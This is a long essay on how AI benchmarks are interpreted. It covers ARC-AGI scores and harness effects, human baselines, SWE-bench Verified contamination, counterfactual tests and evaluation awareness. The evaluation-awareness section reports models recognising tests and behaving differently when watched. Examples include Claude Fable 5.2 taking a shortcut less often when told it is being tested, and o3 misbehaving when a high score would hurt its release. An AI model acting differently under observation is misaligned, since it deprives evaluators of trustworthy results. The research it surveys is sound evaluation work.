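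Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The definition has four main components. Scope is the range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations a system faces differ from those it learned from. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has encountered since. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. Drawing on Cattell's distinction, Chollet says that most benchmarks measure crystallized skill, whereas ARC-AGI is meant to measure something like fluid intelligence.

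To compare systems in this way, a tester has to know what each one started with. Binet could mostly ignore this because pupils in the public schools of Paris had fairly similar upbringings, but a person and a language model don't share a similar background. Chollet therefore stated what knowledge the puzzles assume and tried to keep it close to what people know innately, which the developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler call core knowledge. In ARC-AGI, this includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, a sense of number, and basic geometry such as symmetry and inside versus outside.

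An explicit list improves on the practice of the 1930s because critics can dispute each entry. Geometry looks like the most doubtful entry, given Gonthier's evidence about people who treat mirror images as the same or whose language has no word for "in". An infant may see symmetry and still have to learn that it can be a clue to a puzzle.

Raven's matrices also let test takers eliminate wrong answers from a printed set, whereas the first two versions of ARC-AGI require the solver to produce the whole answer grid with every cell correct. Raven's easy items teach the method for the hard ones, but ARC-AGI's designers tried to give every puzzle its own rule, and they keep the puzzles used for official scoring secret.

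### A puzzle with grey cells

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses a very small puzzle from version 1 as an illustration. The puzzle's grids are three cells by three, and each row of the input contains one grey cell. The solver sees finished examples and then has to colour the output for a new input. The table describes two examples and a new input.

| | First example | Second example | New input |
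|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | grey cell on the right; row turns green | grey cell on the left; row turns red | grey cell on the right |
| Middle row | grey cell in the middle; row turns yellow | grey cell in the middle; row turns yellow | grey cell on the left |
| Bottom row | grey cell on the left; row turns red | grey cell on the left; row turns red | grey cell in the middle |

A rule that fits both examples is that the colour of a row depends on the column of its grey cell: red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. The first example alone would also fit a rule that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red, but the second example rules this out because its top row turns red. The answer is therefore a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

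The puzzle requires no words or facts, but it does require some of the habits that help with Raven's matrices. The solver has to treat the grid as three separate rows. People who disregard the difference between mirror images would have trouble, since only the difference between left and right separates red from green. The solver also has to guess how far the rule extends. Michael Hodel wrote a program that makes wider versions of this puzzle, in which the colour depends on whether the odd cell falls in the left, middle or right third of the row. This rule also fits the original examples, but Beger and colleagues point out that a solver would have little reason to think of it.

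### How models caught up on the first two versions

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and awards prizes for progress on them. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts their history. In the first contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did not help much. In 2024 a team reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the puzzle it is about to answer. Around the end of that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made a much larger advance. The foundation can fairly claim that its puzzles registered this change early, when scores on many other benchmarks had been rising steadily for years.

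Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The winner of that year's contest scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85 per cent and the best reached 91.25. Large commercial models have done better still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on version 1 and 95.8 per cent on version 2 in November 2026.

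The foundation believes practice accounts for some of this. A model could hardly have memorised the answers, because the test puzzles were secret and all different, but they were much like the public ones. A developer could ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few test puzzles would differ much from ones the model had practised.

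Something like this seems to have happened with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While the foundation was testing it on version 2, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or which colour each number stood for. Gemini's training data evidently included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. We can't tell from this how much that exposure raised its score, or whether practising on the puzzles also made the model better at reasoning in general. Jahoda's results with teenagers in Ghana left the same question open.

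Even a very small system can also solve many puzzles of one kind if it is prepared for them. Vahdati and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45 per cent on version 1, though nobody would expect it to do an unrelated task such as writing a letter. A psychologist who gives someone a matrix test can usually expect the score to correlate with other mental abilities, but this network is a reason not to assume the same of machines.

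### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by changing the format. Version 3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a lesson, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

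*ARC-AGI-3* describes the steps its designers took to make the games new. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers and keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions put together. They also made the secret games harder than the 25 public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

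It is easier to keep symbols out of a puzzle than learned habits, though. One of the public games, ls20, gives the player three lives, which is a convention of arcade games, as is a series of levels that get harder. The models and the people in the human tests received the same prompt, which said that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win. Most adults in San Francisco know roughly what to do with a screen of coloured blocks and some keys, but the field studies of block tests give little reason to assume that everybody does.

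A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, its score for the level is (h/a)², up to a limit slightly above 100 per cent. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves does not lower the score.

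At launch the best models all scored below 1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 recorded games played by two slightly newer models. The foundation used AI tools to search the recordings and had a person check the findings. The models often identified what a key did but did not work out how that could help them win. They also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

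In the same article, ARC Prize says that the games isolate abstract reasoning because they are built without the cultural knowledge a model would usually rely on. But the models relied on such knowledge anyway, since leaving Tetris out of a game doesn't stop a model from using what it knows about Tetris. Psychologists who tested people abroad worried mostly that test-takers had seen too few pictures and puzzles, whereas these models did worse because of their knowledge of other games.

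One of the recordings also shows how a success can mislead. In a game called ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The mistake happened to do no harm on that level, but the real rule mattered on the second level, and the model never recovered.

Within half a year the picture had changed completely. This selection from ARC Prize's *Results* gives scores in per cent:

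| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have nearly the same score on version 1 and similar scores on version 2, but they are about 70 points apart on version 3. This would be very odd if all three versions measured a single quality called fluid intelligence. Version 3 may require abilities that the older puzzles hardly test, such as exploring and remembering, or Inkling may owe more of its scores on the first two versions to practice. The two models may also have taken version 3 under different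 conditions, and those conditions matter a great deal.

### One model, two scores

A model takes a test like this through a harness, the software that passes it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. In July 2026, the developers of GPT-5.6 Sol blamed the harness for its 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a low score that puzzled them because the model had finished a Pokémon game. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves with brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

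OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, since most people would also play badly if they forgot after each move why they had made it. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

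When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on secret games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning, and long histories were condensed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

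The foundation also varied how much the model reasoned, from a setting called "none" to one called "max". Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the provider's harness, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning. If the games had been hard for GPT-6 Astra mainly because of the reasoning they required, reducing the reasoning should have lowered its scores in both harnesses, but it made almost no difference in the provider's. The standard score apparently depended largely on how well the model wrote notes to itself. That is a useful skill, but few people would expect it to be a large part of what a reasoning test measures.

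Psychologists would call this "method bias", because the method favours some test-takers over others. The next table combines ARC Prize's list with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reports. ARC Prize does not state which harness produced the scores in its list, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the provider-harness scores in Faisal's article, so its figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably a provider-harness score too.

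| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is eleven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and two points behind it in the second. Gemini 4 Argon is far behind in the first column and nearly level with Claude in the second. A buyer looking for the model that reasons best about unfamiliar problems would reach a different answer from each column.

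The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build some around three public games, then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. In such a case, the score partly measures the skill of the people who built the harness. The foundation also concluded that reading a picture as a table of numbers was probably not what held the model back, since it could do so well on one game through the same text interface.

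This objection is much weaker against the provider's harness, which lets a model keep its own thoughts but gives it no strategy for any particular game. GPT-6 Astra also got its 99.9 per cent on games that the public had not seen. The people in the foundation's tests kept their thoughts from one move to the next too, so the provider's harness seems the fairer of the two for comparing models with people. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9 per cent. That criticism is stronger when companies are compared with each other, because each company's harness is different and the software may account for part of the score.

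The Army psychologists made a similar choice when they gave Beta to men who could not read. This was fairer to those men but made their scores harder to compare with the others'. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, but still thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

### The people behind the 100 per cent

The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games in version 3. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. It does not mean that an ordinary person would solve them all. The designers revised or left out any game that did not meet this standard, so the figure could not have been lower than 100 per cent.

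The testers were 458 members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco (the technical paper gives the number as 486). They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent. Only six of the games were finished by more than half of their players, and the public games are the easier ones. The figures exclude people who rushed through without trying and sessions of 30 actions or fewer, so they miss some people who gave up early. But finishing a game means completing every level. In bp35, at least ten players completed six or more of the nine levels, so most of the players had learned a good deal about the game.

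OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games under the official scoring. That estimate is a better human baseline than 100 per cent. In March 2026 people were still far ahead of models, at 48 per cent against 0.5. By September, GPT-6 Astra had passed the average tester even with the standard harness, on games that the foundation considers harder. Headlines that compared its 62.7 per cent with a human score of 100 wrongly implied that the average tester was still ahead.

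Earlier versions had the same problem. For version 1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the secret puzzles and together solved all of them. Online workers averaged 77 per cent on a different set, the public evaluation puzzles. For version 2, every puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the average test-taker scored 60 per cent. Vahdati and colleagues report these averages in their text, but their comparison table gives human performance as 100 per cent for all three versions, and so compares one machine with the combined successes of a panel of people.

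The baseline for counting actions has changed too. At first the foundation compared models with the second-best human on each level. It then found that in at least one game the fewest possible moves could depend on an early guess, so one lucky player could set a standard that others could not reach by reasoning. It switched to the median player and raised a model's maximum score on each level from 100 to 115 per cent. Scores for both people and models rose by only about half a point.

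The median includes only people who completed the level, so this median player is not the typical tester. On the last level of bp35, the median comes from two people out of fourteen. This makes GPT-6 Astra's result more impressive. With the provider's harness and the "max" setting, it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but says this did not happen.

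Several hundred paid San Franciscans are a far better norm group than Binet's fifteen pupils for each year of age. They are enough to show that people can solve these games without special training, but they don't represent humanity as a whole, and the foundation did not try to balance them by background. The case for calling the games culture-free therefore depends mostly on the designers' list of core knowledge, as the case for Raven's test once depended on the plainness of its figures.

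### Whether a model can use the rule again

A child who has worked out the puzzle with the grey cells can colour in a new grid, but she could also explain the rule, spot a mistake in somebody else's answer or make up another example. A test can rely on a single question because a child who answers it correctly usually has these other abilities too. Beger and colleagues tested whether the same is true of AI models.

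The researchers took the 400 training puzzles of version 1 and asked five models to use each puzzle's rule in five further ways. A model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether each of five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a correct pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. In the grey-cell puzzle, working backwards is easy because a red row must have had its grey cell on the left. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles on the ordinary task, but passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Their ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 was the worst of the five at the ordinary task, but it passed all five further tests on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax M2.5.

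Some of this drop is expected because occasional failures add up across tests. A model that passed each of five unrelated tests 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues examined this effect by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. When they gave it the five different tests again, it failed at least one in 25.5 per cent of trials. When they gave it one kind of test five times, it failed at least once in 20.2 per cent of trials. The difference is real but small, so much of what looks like a failure to reuse the rule may be a model that sometimes makes mistakes on things it can do.

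More strikingly, when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the wrong answer agreed with its own program only about a fifth of the time. Beger and colleagues conclude that models can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. But they gave each test in a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier program and had to work out the rule again from the examples. A person who had forgotten her earlier answer might contradict it too. This makes the result weaker evidence that models do not understand rules, but it is still good evidence that a model can get one grid right and the next one wrong.

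Beger and colleagues also made 50 new puzzles, since several models had probably trained on the old ones. The models passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent of these. The researchers judged the new puzzles somewhat harder than version 1, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the low scores. The new puzzles also have no human score for comparison. Writing a working computer program, in particular, would be too hard for many people who could easily colour in the grid. The models date from early 2026 and mostly ran with little reasoning, so newer ones may well do better.

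ARC Prize said when it launched version 3 that full marks would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this when GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the games. It regards that result as meaningful progress towards generality, but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. A fourth version, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, is supposed to require models to invent new ideas. Chollet's definition is another reason for caution, because it measures intelligence over a stated range of tasks, and 135 small grid games are a narrow range.

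## Test material that AI models have already met

ARC Prize keeps its official test games secret, so a model can practise for them without having seen them. Many other benchmarks are on the public internet, where developers get much of their training text.

Suppose three pupils do surprisingly well at school. Ann saw the maths paper the night before. Ben never saw it, but he worked through twenty years of old papers. Cleo got full marks for conduct because she noticed an inspector at the back of the classroom. We learn almost nothing about Ann's maths from her mark. Ben can evidently do papers of this kind, but we don't know how fast he would pick up something new. We know only that Cleo behaves well when she knows an inspector is there.

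An AI model can be in the position of any or all of these three pupils. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, puts it in Ann's position and raises its score. Practice on a type of task also raises scores, as it did for Ben. Evaluation awareness, recognising that one is being tested, can raise or lower a score. Testers need a different method to detect each.

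### Bug fixes from memory

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to fix the bug or add the feature. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether it broke anything else. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three checking each one.

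Companies quoted SWE-bench Verified in their announcements for a year and a half. OpenAI stopped in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4 per cent). Those 82 make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark, more than the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

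The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail the report did not mention. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who makes a correct repair but gives the function another name fails. As with the phonograph's missing horn, the test-taker needs a particular piece of knowledge as well as the ability being tested. But the original repairs are public, so some models had already seen the details they needed.

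GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. A faulty item can therefore be a good way to detect contamination, just as a pupil who repeats a misprint from the answer key has very probably seen the key.

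OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem in at least some cases. Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given little more than the identification number of one problem, Gemini gave details of both the text and the repair.

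It is much harder to work out how many points contamination added to a score. A model that can recite a fix might also have found it without having seen it. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no figure to subtract from their scores. Comparing different companies' models is also risky, because some may have seen more of the benchmark than others.

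Security during a test can't stop a model from remembering answers it saw in training. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the later history of the code, but this only keeps a model from looking up the human repair during the test. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also lists SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. It includes a blocklist for another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, presumably to stop a model with web search from finding the answers online.

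### Telling memory from reasoning

The cleanest way to find out whether a model relies on memory of a question is to train some models with the question and others without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a 2023 definition based on this idea. For a question x:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

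Suppose models that saw a question in training answer it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If models that didn't see it score 40 per cent, exposure raised accuracy by 50 points, but if they score 88 per cent, it added only 2 points, however widely the question appears online. Nobody will train a large commercial model dozens of times to investigate one question, so testers mostly rely on indirect signs.

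One method is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes researchers doing this with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by removing one answer option. Even a model that can work out the right answer has no way of working out the exact wording of a wrong one. Leading commercial models fill in the missing options correctly far more often than they would by chance.

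Another method is to change the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used it because models sometimes gave correct answers to maths problems without any written reasoning, which could come from either silent reasoning or memory. For example, if a shop has three boxes of twelve eggs and four eggs break, 32 whole eggs remain. If the tester changes the number of broken eggs to seven, the answer becomes 29, but a model working from memory may still give 32. If the tester rewords the original problem and keeps the numbers the same, a model that reasons should still get 32, while one that depends on the remembered wording may fail. A model that passes both checks may still have seen the original, but memory of that one question is a poor explanation for its success.

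### Changing the rules

Ben has practised the method, so new numbers would not make the problem harder for him. To detect this kind of preparation, a tester has to set an equally difficult problem that requires a different method.

Arithmetic in base nine is a simple example. In ordinary base-ten arithmetic, 35 + 48 is 83. In base nine, the answer is 84, because we carry at nine instead of ten. Five and eight make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. The steps are the same in both bases, but people and models have had far more practice with base ten.

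*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models with changes of this general kind, which it called counterfactual tasks. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) reports that there were 11 tasks and that the models included GPT-4 and PaLM-2. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. The researchers checked separately whether a model had understood the new rule. For base nine, a tester might ask which number comes after 8 (it is 10). GPT-4 usually passed such checks, so misunderstanding the rules probably does not explain most of its drop in performance.

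Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, and we would not conclude that they can't add. The drop is better evidence that part of the ordinary score came from practice with the usual rules. It is hard to know how large that part is without giving people the same two versions.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, applied a similar idea to school maths. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) uses it to look for habits such as adding whenever the words "in total" appear, and for trouble with large numbers. If a problem asks how many eggs there are in total in three boxes of twelve, a model with the adding habit would answer 15.

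These early models are long out of date, but researchers still find gaps with newer ones. *MemoReason* (2026) tests whether models answer questions from the document in front of them or from what they already know. It fills each template once with real facts and once with invented ones, keeping the document's structure and the question's logic the same. Models did worse on the invented versions. Some earlier studies compared invented material with a different set of factual questions, so a gap might only mean that one set was harder. The paired design makes that explanation much less likely, although invented names might still be slightly harder to follow.

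*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger gap, but from a weaker comparison. The researchers compared two benchmarks of causal reasoning, CLADDER and CounterBench, made by different teams. Several leading models scored 29 to 44 points lower on CounterBench, where they got 48.6 to 52.2 per cent, about what a coin toss would give. The researchers infer that the models' skill on CLADDER depended on patterns peculiar to it. That may be right, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, a problem that *MemoReason* was designed to avoid.

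The researchers also tried a simple statistical classifier that used only superficial features of the questions' wording. It scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, well above every leading model. A system can therefore do well on this benchmark without any causal reasoning, so a high score would not have proved much either.

Results from all these methods would be easier to interpret if developers published their training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that without it, crediting a good score to generalisation is always speculative. A tester who alters a question can't be sure it is new to the model, because the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar alterations.

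### Recognising a test

Cleo's mark for conduct would be misleading even if she had never seen an inspection before. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests treating a model's result much like one from a contaminated test when the model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it.

In some tests, models' written reasoning now often shows awareness of being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo also had limited time for testing, and did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence about Astra either way.

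The habit can arise without any training on such tests. In March 2026 OpenAI reported on a part of o3's training that was meant only to improve its abilities. During that part, the share of samples from conduct tests in which the model said its conduct was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero on ability tests, although the model reasoned more about graders and rewards in general. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because the length hardly changed in some of the tests.

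But a model may recognise more than it mentions in writing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with results from a comparison of two versions of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
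| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who only read the models' reasoning would have thought that the newer model was less aware of tests. Asking a model whether it suspected a test is also an imperfect measure, since the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while working.

Researchers have therefore tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights anyone can download. In every model, at least one layer scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from real users' prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. The signal may not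 be awareness, because benchmark questions and ordinary chats differ in style, and a model could register that difference without recognising a test.

Donnelly and colleagues got round this by training a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning. With no special instructions, it used the sign in 90.8 per cent of its answers to MMLU questions but never in answer to the harmful requests of HarmBench, a safety benchmark. So it mostly recognised things that looked like exam questions. The researchers then tried several ways of predicting from the model's internal activity whether the sign would appear, and none was reliable. They had made the task easier than it would be in practice, so evaluators cannot yet rely on these methods to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so.

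Recognition matters only if it changes what a model does, and a tester can check this by varying what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was quick and used one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but the difference between successive versions is still a reason not to assume that a result for one model applies to the next.

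Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested plays a smaller role. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers tried to suppress that model's awareness in 2025, it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness seemed to explain only some of its improvement. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with two models, and GPT-6 Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed awareness in its reasoning, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Models don't always write down what they notice, however, so OpenAI may have missed some cases.

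Awareness of being tested can also make results look worse. A model may act carelessly because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real, or it may hold back on a test of ability. In one scenario, o3 learned that a high score would count against its release, and the final version misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of samples. Across OpenAI's scenarios, reasoning about graders accompanied both good and bad conduct, so a tester can't correct for it by lowering every model's score.

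Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them so often (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, it reported that awareness of a test had affected a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gave neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Without these, readers know that the results are doubtful but not how to adjust them.

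### Errors in both directions

The psychologists who took block tests to Uganda and Ghana mostly risked underrating people because the material was unfamiliar. People who evaluate AI more often risk overrating a model that has already seen the test material. Psychologists could let people practise first, as Jahoda did, but AI testers cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from the material.

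An unfamiliar format does sometimes lower models' scores, though. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Some SWE-bench Verified problems have the same fault. One describes a single bug, but its hidden tests cover three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed because of the other two.

Remembered repairs can thus inflate scores on that benchmark, while bad tests can make them too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A model that has seen many of the repairs scores higher by remembering them and may also pass the bad tests, whereas a model that has seen none gets the full penalty from those tests.

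People who take an intelligence test know they are being tested, and psychologists want them to know so that they try their best. A model's knowing that it is being tested is usually harmless when the tester wants to find out what it can do, but it is a problem when the tester wants to know how the model normally behaves, since most of its users are not testing it.

### Whether practice is cheating

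A natural objection is that everyone gets good at things through practice. Nobody thinks less of a surgeon for having done an operation four hundred times, and a company that wants its software repaired has no reason to care how a model learned to repair it.

This answer works for practice on a type of task, if we read the score as a measure of skill at that type, but it doesn't excuse contamination. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified matter to users only as a sample of the other bugs that programmers will want fixed, and a model that remembers those 500 fixes may be no better at the next one. Even an uncontaminated skill score needs to be checked against the work itself. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review AI solutions that had passed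 the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these solutions.

Practice is a serious problem if we read a benchmark score as a measure of the ability to learn. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for how much practice a system needed, but the score doesn't, and developers seldom publish the amount.

Practice may sometimes improve ability in general, as studying mathematics may help a person think more clearly. Researchers can test this by giving a model tasks unlike those it practised. In the 2023 experiments with changed rules, models kept some ability, but the results suggested that much of what they had learned was narrow. The newer comparisons suggest that familiar material still helps, but they were not designed to measure how far practice on one kind of task carries over to another.

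Whether practice spoils a score depends on how the score will be used. A firm that maintains Django websites can reasonably prefer the model that has practised most on Django. To find out how that model would cope with a programming language invented next year, the firm should test it on a language the model has never used.

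## Whether intelligence is the same thing everywhere

The firm with the Django websites can check a test against the work it wants done. A psychologist measuring intelligence has nothing so definite to check against, and people in different places may mean different things by the word. A test can therefore use familiar material and still have construct bias, because only one group would call what it measures intelligence, or show intelligence in that way.

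Kroupin and colleagues found a likely case among unschooled children they tested on the border of Namibia and Angola. When asked, nearly all British children over five switched from sorting cards by one feature to sorting them by another. Of the 20 unschooled children over ten, seven kept sorting by the first feature, although they had passed a check that they understood the task. Switching rules on request is probably a good sign of self-control only where children often have to follow arbitrary rules, so replacing one of the cards would not fix the test. Psychologists often treat this task as a sign of how far the front part of the brain has developed. That reading would place the seven behind British five-year-olds, even though ten-year-olds in the region look after livestock and younger siblings.

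### Cole's argument

Michael Cole thinks that no intelligence test can escape the problem. An early version of his essay appeared in 1981 as *Mind as a Cultural Achievement*. The later version, *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing*, contains an argument that we can set out in five steps:

1. Nobody can test everything that people do, so a test maker has to choose a sample of tasks.
2. The sensible tasks to choose are ones that the surrounding society values enough to teach.
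3. Of these, the test maker keeps the ones that some people master earlier or better than others, as Binet did.
4. Societies value different activities, and their members differ from one another in different ones.
5. Test makers in different societies will therefore produce different tests, even if they all use the same method, and none of these tests is the neutral one.

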